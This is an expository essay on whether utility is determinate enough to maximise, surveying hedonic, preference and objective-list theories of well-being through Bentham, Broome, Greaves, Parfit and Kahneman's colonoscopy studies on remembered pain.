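# Is Utility Determinate Enough to Maximise?

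## What "utility" means and why utilitarianism has to add it up

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that one should do whatever produces the most total utility. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham first stated it clearly in the late eighteenth century, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it in the nineteenth. Economists have since used it to design tax systems, and health economists reason in a similar way when they compare treatments. Applying the theory requires knowing what utility is, and utilitarians define it differently. On the hedonic reading, utility is the balance of pleasure over pain. On the preference reading, it is the satisfaction of a person's preferences. On the list reading, it is the possession of goods such as knowledge or friendship, which benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

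Utility is whatever utilitarianism adds up. Most utilitarians hold that this is well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it, but they disagree about what well-being consists in.

### Bentham's definition

For Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), utility is the property of an object by which it tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", all of which he says come to the same thing in the present case. An umbrella has utility to the extent that it keeps its owner from being miserable in the rain, so its utility is distinct from the owner's happiness.

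Bentham could equate benefit with pleasure because he thought that a thing is in someone's interest when it adds to the sum total of his pleasures or takes away from the sum total of his pains. Anyone who doubts this has reason to distinguish the two, even in ordinary cases. In *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, the economist David Friedman asks the reader to imagine dying six months from now, either with several months' warning or by complete surprise. Months of knowing would be very unpleasant, so if utility is a pleasant state of mind, the surprise is almost certainly better. Friedman thinks many of us would still choose the warning, because we have things to say to our children and projects to finish. He reports no survey, so "many" is his guess. But if even one person chooses the warning and is right about her own interests, then benefit and pleasure are not the same, and "produce the most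 utility" requires a different choice for her depending on which of them it means.

Bentham came to dislike the word "utility". In a note dated July 1822, he complained that it points less clearly to pleasure and pain than "happiness" or "felicity" does, and that it does not make the reader think of the number of people affected. He had found this an obstacle to winning people over, and spoke instead of the "greatest happiness" principle.

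### From pleasure to preference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, Bentham took the term "utility" from David Hume and the link between happiness, pleasure and pain from the French philosopher Helvétius. The philosopher John Broome (1991) explains in *Utility* that the word ordinarily means usefulness, and that Bentham narrowed it to usefulness in producing good. The economist W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in 1871. After Jevons, according to Broome (1999) in *‘Utility’*, a reprint of the article, economists stopped using "utility" for an object's tendency to produce good and began using it for the good produced. A person's utility now meant her own good rather than her usefulness to those around her. Francis Edgeworth, who published his utilitarian economics in 1881, still thought of that good as pleasure.

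Economists then stopped defining utility as pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto began to rebuild economic theory on preferences around 1900, and by the 1930s Lionel Robbins and John Hicks were doing the same in Britain. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, gives two reasons for the change. The resulting theory was neater, and economists claimed that they could observe preferences but not pleasure. A utility function became a way to write a preference order in numbers. If someone would choose an apple over an orange, an economist can record that preference by giving the orange 1 and the apple 2, or equally well by giving the orange 1 and the apple 200.

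So economists ended up with one word for two things, which Broome objects to. He returns to this complaint in *Lessons from economics* and explains how the confusion arises. In the theory of consumer behaviour, one thing has more utility than another for a person if and only if she prefers it. It follows by definition that people's preferences maximise their utility, but this doesn't show whether they are any better off. When economists judge policies, however, they write the value of a state of affairs as a function of everyone's utilities, and there "utility" has to mean the person's good. A reader who carries the word from one context to the other will conclude that people always prefer what is better for them, which no one has argued for.

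This is false, at least of people's actual preferences. *Ethics out of Economics* (Broome 1999) gives the example of Broome's own toothbrushing. He brushes thoroughly twice a day because he believes it is good for his teeth, but his dentist has begun to hint that he is wearing them out. If the dentist is right, thorough brushing has more utility for Broome in the technical sense but is worse for him.

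Broome suspects that the ambiguity led some economists into the preference reading without their noticing, though he allows that an economist may simply hold that a person's good consists in getting what she prefers. Even economists who hold that view need separate terms for preference and good, because with one word for both they can only say that utility is utility. Broome advises using "good", "well-being" or "benefit" for a person's good instead of "utility". He thinks the ambiguity does the most damage with von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, the numbers that economists derive from a person's preferences among gambles.

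### The parts of utilitarianism

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves separates textbook utilitarianism into three components. The first is hedonism, a theory of well-being. The second is summation, a rule for getting from each person's well-being to the goodness of the whole state of affairs. The third is the claim that one ought to bring about the best state of affairs one can. Broome's version has a fourth principle, that the goodness of a state of affairs is its goodness for people (and, nearly all utilitarians would now add, for animals).

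One can change any of these without changing the others. Rule utilitarians still add up utility, but they use the total to judge rules instead of single acts. If punishing an innocent man would prevent a deadly riot, a utilitarian who judges act by act may have to punish him, while a rule utilitarian can object that a society with firm rules of justice is happier on the whole. Modern utilitarians have most often given up hedonism, and the theory survives without it as long as another account of well-being replaces it.

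Whatever fills the gap has to be something one can add. Bentham took the interest of a community to be the sum of the interests of its members, and Greaves remarks that one searches his work in vain for any argument for summing in particular. It is not the only possibility. Write *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on for the well-being of each person. The utilitarian ranks states of affairs by

*G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + …

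Many welfare economists prefer to give extra weight to the badly off, and rank by

*G* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + *f*(*g*₃) + …

where *f* is a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root. Take a society of two people with well-being 100 and 0, and another in which both have 36. The plain sum favours the unequal society, by 100 to 72. With square roots the equal society wins, by 12 to 10. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi tried to supply the missing argument for the plain sum, using the theory of rational choice under risk.

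Adding utilities requires more information than ranking them. Consider one of Broome's examples, a health service that has to weigh hip replacements, which make lives better, against heart replacements, which make them longer. Suppose it can afford only one operation. The hip patient would rather have the new hip than not, and the heart patient would rather have the new heart, but these two rankings don't show which operation would do more good. A utilitarian needs to know how much each patient stands to gain. An ordinal scale shows only what is better than what, so she needs a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful. She also needs to be able to compare one person's differences with another's.

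Utilitarians have also been wrong about how maximising total well-being would distribute money. Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou argued that it favours equality, because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Broome calls this a bad argument. It draws a conclusion about two different people from the fact that each further pound does less for the same person. That follows only if wealth turns into well-being at the same rate for everyone, and Broome thinks it plainly doesn't. Edgeworth saw that if some people get more well-being out of money than others do, the largest total may require giving them more of it, and he accepted that conclusion.

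### Optimisers, objectives and proxies

An optimiser is a person, institution or machine that searches for the option scoring highest on some objective, the function it is set to maximise. Often people can't put what matters into the objective directly, so they use a measurable quantity, called a proxy, instead.

A ministry that wants emergency patients to do well might tell a hospital to maximise the share of them seen within four hours. The hospital is the optimiser, and the share is its objective and a proxy for the patients' health. Both may improve for a while, since prompt treatment is usually better. But if a patient has already waited four hours and ten minutes, seeing her next doesn't raise the share, whereas seeing a man with a sprained ankle who has waited three hours and fifty minutes does. A hospital that aimed only to raise the share would leave her waiting.

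In this story everyone knows roughly what the ministry wanted, and the number is an imperfect measure of it. Utility poses a further difficulty, because people who agree that a number is only a stand-in may still disagree about what it stands in for.

### Four ways to be unsure what a word covers

That difficulty might be a problem of measurement, but it might equally be one of three other problems, and each of the four calls for a different remedy.

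When a word has several meanings, as "utility" does in economics, the speaker should specify which one she intends. Sometimes she can't, because no one has yet noticed the difference. Greaves's example is "mass" in Newtonian physics. Newton's followers held that momentum is mass times velocity and that mass does not vary with velocity. According to special relativity, no single quantity fits both claims. Rest mass does not vary with velocity, but momentum is relativistic mass times velocity. Greaves follows the philosopher Hartry Field in concluding that there is no fact about which of the two the Newtonians meant.

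A word can be vague. Our use of "bald" doesn't fix the number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and speakers have no such number in mind.

In other disputes, the word is clear enough, but people disagree about the correct theory of the thing it refers to. Eighteenth-century chemists argued over whether heat was a fluid or a motion of particles. They were all talking about what makes a kettle hot, and some of them were wrong. Hedonists and their critics often see their dispute the same way. They think both sides use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it, and that one side has a false account of it. If they are right, defining the word won't settle the dispute, and they will need arguments about well-being itself.

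Finally, a quantity can be definite even if it is hard to measure. Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs when he died, though we will never know it. Operationalists, however, hold that a concept has determinate content only if a measuring procedure goes with it. Greaves finds this much too strict because it would rule out "mass" and much else in physics. One can't define mass by a measuring procedure without bringing in force or some other theoretical notion. So the lack of a pleasure meter doesn't prove that pleasure has no amount. She also rejects the opposite view, that a speaker's own sense of grasping a concept guarantees that it has determinate content. Someone might badly want to know whether the Prime Minister's house is *blorg*, but if no one has ever used "blorg" outside that question, there is nothing to know, however strongly he feels that there is. If Alasdair MacIntyre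 is right that utility has no clear content, then "utility" has much the same problem as "blorg".

### Twice as big

Greaves stops short of calling such words empty. A team storing cubic packages in a room whose doorways have different widths might ask whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length. If it means twice the face area, a doorway about 1.41 times as wide is enough, and if it means twice the volume, about 1.26 times. Ordinary talk of size settles which of two cubes is bigger, but people have never needed to settle what "twice as big" means, so the question has no correct answer.

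She defines an admissible interpretation as a completely precise way of assigning meanings that does not conflict with existing usage. A sentence is true if it is true on all admissible interpretations, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. Likewise, an admissible reading of "utility" is a precise meaning that fits established use of the word as well as its rivals do. This excludes arbitrary redefinition. As Greaves points out, we cannot decide that "the eradication of poverty" means owning a powerful particle accelerator and then claim to have eradicated poverty. A determinate verdict is a ranking of two options that is the same on every admissible reading.

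A word can be indeterminate without making every statement that uses it indeterminate. "The bigger package needs a wider doorway" is true on all three readings of size. So is "a doorway twice as wide will do", and a team with such a doorway can continue its work.

Adding makes the problem worse. Suppose one load is a single cube of side 3 and another is a pair of cubes of side 2. The pair is bigger by total side length, 4 to 3, but the single cube is bigger by face area, 9 to 8, and by volume, 27 to 16. All three scales rank any two single cubes in the same order, but they can rank loads differently. Utilitarians face the same problem because they compare totals of utility across people.

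Greaves's own claim about utilitarianism is of this limited sort. She argues, tentatively, that before the 1940s "well-being" was indeterminate between several ways of putting numbers on a ranking of possible lives, and she grants for the sake of argument that all of them agree on the ranking itself. Pleasure, preference satisfaction and a list of goods can also differ over the ranking, as the choice between a warning and a sudden death suggests, so treating them as rival admissible readings goes further than she does. A hedonist will reject this further step because she thinks the preference reading is a false theory of well-being, as the fluid theory was a false theory of heat, rather than an equally good meaning of the word. She can still accept any verdict on which all the readings agree, since it holds whichever of them is correct. The dispute matters when the readings disagree about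 which option contains more utility. The hedonist then thinks her reading gives the correct answer, while someone who regards the word as indeterminate thinks there isn't one.

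## Three readings of utility: pleasure, preference satisfaction and a list of goods

We need to know exactly what each reading counts to find the cases on which they disagree. The usual classification comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked what would make a person's life go as well as possible for that person, and found three kinds of answer, which match the three readings: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

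Each reading is a family of theories, and two theories in the same family can differ about a case as sharply as theories from different families. Theories from different families can also agree about every case and differ only in their explanations. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, distinguishes the question of which things make a life go well from that of what makes those things good. A hedonist and a desire theorist might both hold that only enjoyable experiences count, the hedonist because they are pleasant and the desire theorist because people want them. Someone adding up utility would get the same total on either view.

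### Pleasure

On the hedonic reading, a person's utility is her pleasure minus her pain, and Bentham measured a pleasure chiefly by its intensity and duration. Richard Brandt (1982), in *Two Concepts of Utility*, a chapter of the collection *The Limits of Utilitarianism*, worked out how to compare two actions on this basis. Suppose someone can do either A or B for a friend. For each future moment of her life, he takes how happy she would be if he did A and subtracts how happy she would be if he did B. On a graph, the result lies above the axis when A leaves her happier and below it when B does. A is better for her if the area above the axis is larger than the area below it, or in symbols

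∫ [*a*(*t*) − *b*(*t*)] d*t* > 0

where *a*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) are her happiness at time *t* after A and after B. A utilitarian draws such a graph for everyone and adds the results. Brandt concedes that the measuring may be difficult, but he thinks it is clear what one would be measuring.

That depends on what pleasure is. Some hedonists think it is a single feeling, like an itch or nausea but pleasant. Parfit thought that introspection shows otherwise. Quenching an intense thirst doesn't feel like reading a tragedy, and neither feels like knowing that one's child is happy. He argued that they are alike because the person wants each experience while she is having it, and that the more she wants it, the more pleasant it is. He cited people who take certain drugs and report that their sensations feel the same but no longer bother them. We would call those drugs painkillers, which suggests that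 a pain is bad because the person dislikes it.

Those who think all pleasures share a single feeling can reply that colours also look very different from one another but are all colours, an analogy Crisp mentions. They can also cite Heathwood's case, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, of stepping barefoot on a tack, where the hurting seems to belong to the sensation itself. Those who agree with Parfit have to treat this as an illusion, perhaps one that arises because we project our dislike onto a neutral sensation.

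The dispute affects what hedonists are committed to. If pleasure is one feeling among others, a person could have a great deal of it and not care, and a hedonist would have to say that it benefits her anyway. That can't happen if pleasure consists in her attitude, but then it matters which attitude counts. For Brandt, a person enjoys an experience when it makes her want, at that moment, to continue it for its own sake. Parfit's preference-hedonist asks which experience she prefers, knowing what both are like. Parfit borrows a case from the philosopher James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkilling drugs because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Euphoria is the more pleasant state in any ordinary sense, but on preference-hedonism, thinking clearly in pain was better for Freud. So two doctors who both aimed to maximise the quality of a patient's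 experience could disagree about whether to give painkillers.

Thomas Carlyle dismissed the hedonism in utilitarianism as a "philosophy of swine" because it puts all pleasures on a par. Crisp illustrates the objection with a soul waiting to be born, who can choose eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which has faint pleasures and lasts as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains 80 million units of pleasure and the oyster gets one unit a year, the oyster's life will contain more pleasure in total after 80 million years. Some people accept this, but many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Mill agreed with them. He held that pleasures differ in quality as well as in duration and intensity, and that the choices of people who know both kinds of pleasure prove this.

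The old objection is that Mill had stopped being a hedonist. If intensity and duration settle how pleasant an experience is, the extra value of reading Shakespeare has to come from something else, such as its nobility. Crisp allows that a hedonist could say that nobility makes the experience more pleasant and that only the pleasantness counts. But it's hard to see how nobility would do that, or why Mill didn't simply call nobility good and so begin a list of goods.

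J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), thought the quarrel between Bentham and Mill makes little difference in practice, because poetry leads to more pleasure later than the parlour game of pushpin does. Readers of poetry are less likely to get bored with it, and it may sharpen their sympathy for others. Similarly, an unhappy Socrates makes life better for everybody around him. But Smart found it hard to accept that a contented sheep is as good, in itself, as a contented philosopher. If it were, we ought ideally to let the human population shrink to the number of shepherds needed to keep countless sheep comfortable.

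The best argument for hedonism is that pleasure seems good to nearly everybody, and it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoyed it. The most famous objection is the experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine gives its user whatever experiences she thinks most valuable or enjoyable, such as writing a great novel or attending an early Rolling Stones concert. She won't know she is on it, and it never breaks down. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a bad mistake, because we want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person. A hedonist has to say that plugging in would be better for anyone whose life outside would be less pleasant.

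Smart's electrode operator raises the same worry, though he has no false beliefs about his life. Olds and Milner had put electrodes into the brains of rats, and some of the rats pressed a lever to stimulate themselves every few seconds for hours, neglecting their food. Smart imagines a man who does his full share of work in the office and then spends his evenings at the switch, with no ill effects. This is his greatest pleasure, and he wouldn't change places with anyone. Smart concludes that a pure hedonist would have to be satisfied with a society of such people. Most of us aren't satisfied, and Smart thinks this is partly because we would be contented once we had started but are not contented now at the prospect. He adds that calling someone "happy" partly expresses approval of his condition, so two utilitarians who agree on all the facts might still disagree about whether the operator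 is happy.

Crisp thinks that hedonists do best to admit that such cases feel compelling and then explain why. A person who thinks only of her own pleasure can't lose herself in a game or a book, so she gets less pleasure. People who value writing novels for its own sake will probably enjoy their lives more, so a hedonist can welcome the convictions that make the machine seem objectionable. This explains how we could come to have those convictions if hedonism were true, but it doesn't show that hedonism is true.

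### Preferences

On the preference reading, a person has more utility the more of her preferences are satisfied. For Brandt, to desire something is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that make it more likely, to be pleased on learning that it will happen, and to be disappointed on learning that it won't. On the simplest account, the desire is satisfied if the thing happens, even if the person feels nothing or never finds out.

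Preference-satisfaction theories usually count only what a person wants for its own sake. Suppose she wants Z, and wants W, X and Y only as steps towards it. If each step also added to her utility, a plan that achieved all four could score higher than a plan that achieved only V, which she wants more than Z.

This reading gets the experience machine right, at least for those who share Nozick's reaction. Someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. The more general argument for the reading starts from Peter Railton's conviction that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, illustrates it with Henry, who learns from a philosophy book that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life, so he works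 through an entomology textbook and acquires a vast knowledge of insects. He doesn't care about it and never will, and it is of no use to him. Heathwood expects most readers to agree that Henry has gained nothing.

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people take to be a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If every fulfilled desire counts, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit finds this implausible, and Griffin objects more generally that people have desires about so much of the world that many of them have nothing to do with how their own lives go.

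Parfit's remedy, which he called the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. He illustrates it with an exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, that is not bad for the exile on this theory, however much he wanted the child to live. If the children's lives fail because of mistakes he made in raising them, that is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent. Parfit held that this would be bad for him even if their lives failed after his death.

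Mark Overvold wanted a similar restriction for another reason, which he gives in *Self-interest and Getting What You Want*, a chapter in the same collection as Brandt's. Someone who knowingly dies to save another person has done what he most wanted, all things considered. If getting what he most wants is always best for him, he hasn't sacrificed anything. Overvold therefore counts a desire only if its object requires the person to exist at the time, and only to the extent that he wants it because of his own part in it.

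Heathwood thinks both restrictions exclude too much. Many supporters want their team to win as strongly as they want anything for themselves, and a win seems like a good thing in their lives, but it isn't about their lives. Another option is to count only desires whose fulfilment the person learns of, which gives the expected answer about both the stranger and the team. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon would still object that someone may be curious whether a star has a certain chemical composition, and it would be odd to think she is better off if it does. Other desire theorists keep the unrestricted view and say that Parfit did benefit from the cure, if only slightly. Heathwood reports that the problem has no accepted solution.

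People also want things that harm them. Someone may want to eat a dish without knowing that she is allergic to it. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed. Murphy (1999) finds a remarkable consensus on this, although the theorists disagree about how much she must know. Sidgwick and Railton require full information, while Brandt, when he held such a theory, required only knowledge of established facts.

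Heathwood doubts that the allergy case calls for this change. Getting the food she wants may be good for her in itself, even though the meal is bad for her overall because it frustrates her many desires not to be ill. Informed desires also raise a problem, because what she would want if she knew everything might bore or disgust her as she is. Crisp therefore insists that she must actually have the desire. If she benefits from things she doesn't want, merely because she would want them if she knew more, the theory has become a list of goods with an unusual method for choosing them.

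More information doesn't solve the problem raised by John Rawls's grass-counter. In Parfit's version, a man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting the blades of grass on various lawns. He has made no mistake about the facts. Heathwood warns that if a desire theorist replies that no properly idealised person would want this, and by "properly idealised" means wanting the right things, she has adopted a list of goods without admitting it. Rawls accepted that such a life could be good for the man, as do other defenders, who point out that this doesn't make it admirable.

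For Brandt, the fundamental difficulty is that desires change. He imagines choosing between a Greek lexicon and a ten-speed bicycle, which cost about the same, for his son's twentieth birthday. From the age of 6 to 18, the son wants a bicycle with a strength of 10 and a lexicon with a strength of 0. From 19 until some time after 20, he wants the lexicon at 15 and the bicycle at 5. After that, the lexicon drops to 1 and the bicycle stays at 5. Brandt doesn't do the sums, but suppose that the enthusiasm for Greek lasts two years, that the son dies on his eighty-first birthday, and that we add up the strengths once for each year. The bicycle then scores 440 to the lexicon's 90 over his whole life, and 305 to 75 from the birthday onwards. If only his desires on the day of the gift count, the lexicon scores 15 and the bicycle 5.

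Brandt found a problem with every way of adding up a person's desires over time. Counting a whole lifetime gives weight to what the son wanted at eight, and to years in which he never thought about the matter. But ignoring past desires seems wrong when a lifelong sceptic, who wants no priest at his deathbed and fears that he will weaken, does weaken and asks for one. Counting only present desires leaves out years of later regret. R. M. Hare, another defender of the preference reading, proposed counting only desires about what happens at the time one has them. Heathwood tests this on a man who looks forward for years to skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. Under Hare's rule he should stay on the ground, which seems right unless he then spends years wishing he had jumped.

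Brandt had once defended a desire theory, and this problem convinced him that no version of it would work. Heathwood agrees that the problem defeats the simple version but thinks that a better one survives. Brandt returned to a happiness theory. He defines enjoyment by what an experience makes a person want, so a desire theorist can reply that his theory is still a desire theory, limited to experiences. Brandt answers that what counts is wanting the experience to continue, but he doesn't rely on this fine distinction. He also thinks that maximising utility will probably require different actions depending on whether utility means happiness or desire satisfaction. People mostly want what they have enjoyed before, so giving them what they want tends to make them happy. But they also pick up desires from their parents, such as a horror of low-status work, so someone can spend his life avoiding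 the job that would have made him happy.

Parfit uses the case of an addict to question whether we should add desires up at all. He imagines offering to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though going without for more than an hour would hurt, and you will have a guaranteed supply for life. You have a mild preference not to be an addict. On what Parfit calls a summative theory, thousands of strong, satisfied morning desires outweigh that one frustrated preference, so he benefits you by making you an addict.

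Parfit shows that we cannot simply disregard desires that a person would prefer not to have, because someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire that her agony stop, and that desire surely counts. His own answer is to count only global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so that life is better for you. Global preferences also let him choose fifty superb years over an endless life barely worth living, whereas a sum would eventually favour the endless life, as it did the oyster's. On this view, one can no longer find a person's utility by adding up the moments of her life, although a utilitarian still has to add her utility to everyone else's.

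### Learning to want little

People often stop wanting what they can't get, and philosophers call the preferences that result adaptive. A woman who grew up where girls don't go to school, for example, might never have thought of learning to read, and might have most of the few things she wants. She would then be doing well by her actual desires and, if she is cheerful, on the hedonic reading too. Both readings allow that she could have done better, since schooling might have given her pleasures and ambitions that she can't now imagine. But if schooling would have left her no happier and no more satisfied, both readings imply that she is no worse off without it.

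In a more extreme case from Thomas Nagel, an intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him like a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. Nagel thinks this is a misfortune for the man himself, even though he doesn't mind. Appealing to informed desires might deal with the woman's case, and with that of a young monk in Crisp's article who stays in his monastery only because he has no conception of life outside. It doesn't help much with Nagel's patient, who can no longer take the information in.

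Even with full information, a preference theory faces a difficulty, because changing someone's circumstances can change what she wants. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends and a career you have no interest in, and to give you a "complacency pill" that will gradually make you want all of it. Should we judge the new life by the desires you have now or by those you would have then? In one of Parfit's cases, if we judge every alternative by the person's actual desires, the verdict depends on which alternative he chooses. He stays at home to read *King Lear*, is glad he did, and infers that it was the better evening. Had he gone to a party instead, he would have been glad of that and concluded that the party was better. So Parfit judges each alternative by the desires the person would have in it, and Heathwood defends a theory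 of the same kind. The drawback is that, on such a theory, making someone want less can be as good for her as giving her more.

### A list of goods

Anyone who thinks the woman is missing something, however content she would be either way, has a reason to adopt a list. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, losing one's liberty and taking pleasure in cruelty. The list can include pleasure, as long as it also includes other goods.

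List theorists disagree about what belongs on the list. Smart, who was not a list theorist, tested whether cruel pleasures are bad by imagining a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people are being tormented, and delights in it. Smart thought this universe better than one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief and grieves, because the sadist is happy and can't hurt anybody.

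Crisp says that a list theorist can only rely on considered judgement to decide what belongs on the list, and that hedonists and desire theorists are in the same position. If someone claims that only friendship and pleasure matter, one can try to show her that knowledge also makes people better off. Perfectionists choose the items that perfect human nature, and others appeal to basic needs. Some recent writers think that the right account of well-being differs between adults and children, or between humans and other animals.

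A utilitarian who accepts a list of goods also has to know how much friendship makes up for how much ignorance, or she can't work out one person's total, let alone everyone's. Heathwood counts this against theories with several basic goods. Scanlon doubts that we will ever have a theory of how such goods compare, because so much depends on context. Crisp replies that people do compare them, for instance when they consider a highly paid job far from their friends and family. This shows that people can choose between such goods, but it doesn't give a rate of exchange that would hold for other people.

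The strongest argument for a list concerns the order of explanation. On the Success Theory, being deceived is bad for a person because she doesn't want it, whereas a list theorist says she doesn't want it because it is bad for her. Crisp sides with the list theorist, arguing that people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, and that their reason for thinking so isn't that it would satisfy their desire. The argument is less persuasive about pain, which may be different if Parfit is right about the painkillers.

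The main difficulty is the case of Henry and his insects. If knowledge benefits people whether or not they care about it, it benefited Henry, and many people find this élitist. Crisp answers that a theory could be élitist and true, and that the list might include running one's own life. He adds that a theory of well-being doesn't by itself justify interference, since one can believe that opera is good for people and that nobody should make them go. A utilitarian can't rely on that last reply, because she is supposed to produce as much well-being as she can, whatever it consists in. To oppose forcing people to go, she would need to show that it does more harm than good.

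Hybrid theories meet the objection by requiring both the good thing and the person's attachment to it. Parfit sketched one at the end of his appendix. Hedonists often argue that knowledge would be worth nothing to someone who neither enjoyed nor wanted it, and conclude that all the value was in the pleasure. Parfit points out that this assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge without enjoyment might be worth little, and so might enjoyment of something worthless, but knowledge and enjoyment of it together might be worth a great deal. Parfit didn't commit to this view, though Heathwood suspects he found it the most attractive.

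On a hybrid theory, Henry gains nothing until he starts to care about insects. The grass-counter is in a worse position. He enjoys counting, which is worthless, and he would not enjoy his achievements in mathematics, so neither life would be very good for him. To help him, a hybrid theorist would have to change what he enjoys.

### The cases side by side

Because philosophers designed these cases to separate the theories, the cases exaggerate how often the theories disagree. Heathwood points out that some acts are harmful, and others beneficial, on all the theories he considers. But the cases show that choosing one of the three readings isn't enough to get a verdict. For example, whether the addict is better off depends on which version of the preference reading one holds.

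| Case | Hedonic reading | Preference reading | List reading | Hybrid view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging into the experience machine | Better, if life outside is less pleasant | Worse for anyone who wants to do things and not just seem to | Worse, unless the added pleasure outweighs the lost achievements and friendships | Worse: enjoyment without the real goods |
| Becoming an electrode operator | Better, if nothing else would be as pleasant | Worse by the desires he has beforehand; possibly better by those he has afterwards | Worse, if the pleasure displaces more important goods | Worse, if it displaces good things he would have enjoyed |
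| The stranger's unseen recovery | No difference to Parfit | Better if all desires count; no difference if only desires about his own life do | No difference | No difference |
| Addiction with a guaranteed supply | Almost no difference | Better on a summative theory; worse on a global one | No better; worse if dependence is on the list of bad things | No better |
| Counting grass instead of doing mathematics | Better, if he enjoys it more | Better, even if he is fully informed | Worse | Little value in either life |
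| Being content with little | Good, if she is cheerful | Good by her actual desires; possibly poor by informed ones | Poor, if she lacks important goods | Poor, and new goods help only once she cares about them |

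## Evidence that the readings recommend different choices

Psychologists and economists have gathered some evidence on how often the readings disagree outside thought experiments. Nearly all of it concerns the hedonic and preference readings, because researchers can ask people how they feel and what they would choose, but have no comparable way to find out how much an item on a list of goods is worth.

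Economists infer utility from choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choice. They contrast it with experienced utility, which is how pleasant or painful the outcome is to live through. In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. An economist who watched him choose would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

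Most people remember a shock from a toaster. But they too have to rely on memory when they decide whether to repeat something, and their memories could be wrong about how pleasant it was. To test this, Kahneman and colleagues needed some finer distinctions. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. Remembered utility is her verdict on the whole episode afterwards, and predicted utility is what she expects beforehand. Total utility is the amount of pleasure or pain the episode contained, which they calculate from its moments:

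total utility = ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *u*(*t*) is the instant utility at time *t*, and *v* converts her ratings into amounts, with a neutral moment counting as zero. (Whether ratings can be converted into amounts at all is a separate problem.)

The formula rests on three main assumptions. First, adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged. Second, making a moment more pleasant never lowers the total. Third, replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever came before or after it. Together they imply that the order of the moments doesn't matter. If someone would rather have the best day of her holiday at the end, she must either enjoy the holiday more that way, which her ratings should already reflect, or want something besides pleasure.

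### Remembered pain

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier asked patients at a Toronto hospital to rate their pain every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, and afterwards to rate the total pain they had felt. According to Kahneman and colleagues, these later ratings had a correlation of .67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain at the end, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. Their correlation with the length of the procedure was only .03, although some procedures took much longer than others.

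*QALYs versus Experience* (Kahneman, 2008) describes two of the patients. Patient A's colonoscopy lasted eight minutes and stopped while he was in severe pain. Patient B's lasted 22 minutes and included more pain at every level of intensity, but it tapered off. Anyone looking at the two records would say B had the worse time, yet A remembered his procedure as worse than B remembered his. The doctors neglected duration as well. Their opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had almost nothing to do with how long the procedure had taken.

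If endings matter this much, a doctor could improve a patient's memory of a colonoscopy by making it longer. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which is uncomfortable but usually hurts less than what came before. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 for the others. They later rated the total discomfort of the procedure at 4.4, against 4.9 for the others.

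That difference is modest, and the evidence that it changed what patients did is weaker. Over the next five years or so, 53% of the patients who had the longer procedure came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the rest. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical histories, their reasons for the procedure and the doctors' findings.

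The trial also raises a doubt about the peak-end rule. Patients' later ratings correlated more strongly with their average pain over the whole procedure (.56) than with their worst pain (.44) or their pain at the end (.33). Redelmeier and colleagues don't report a figure for peak and end combined, so this isn't a direct test of the rule, but a plain average might describe memory just as well. Duration neglect held up better, as the correlation between ratings and the length of the procedure was .10. This finding matters more for comparing the readings, because an average ignores duration just as the peak-end rule does, whereas on the hedonic reading an hour of steady pain is twice as bad as half an hour.

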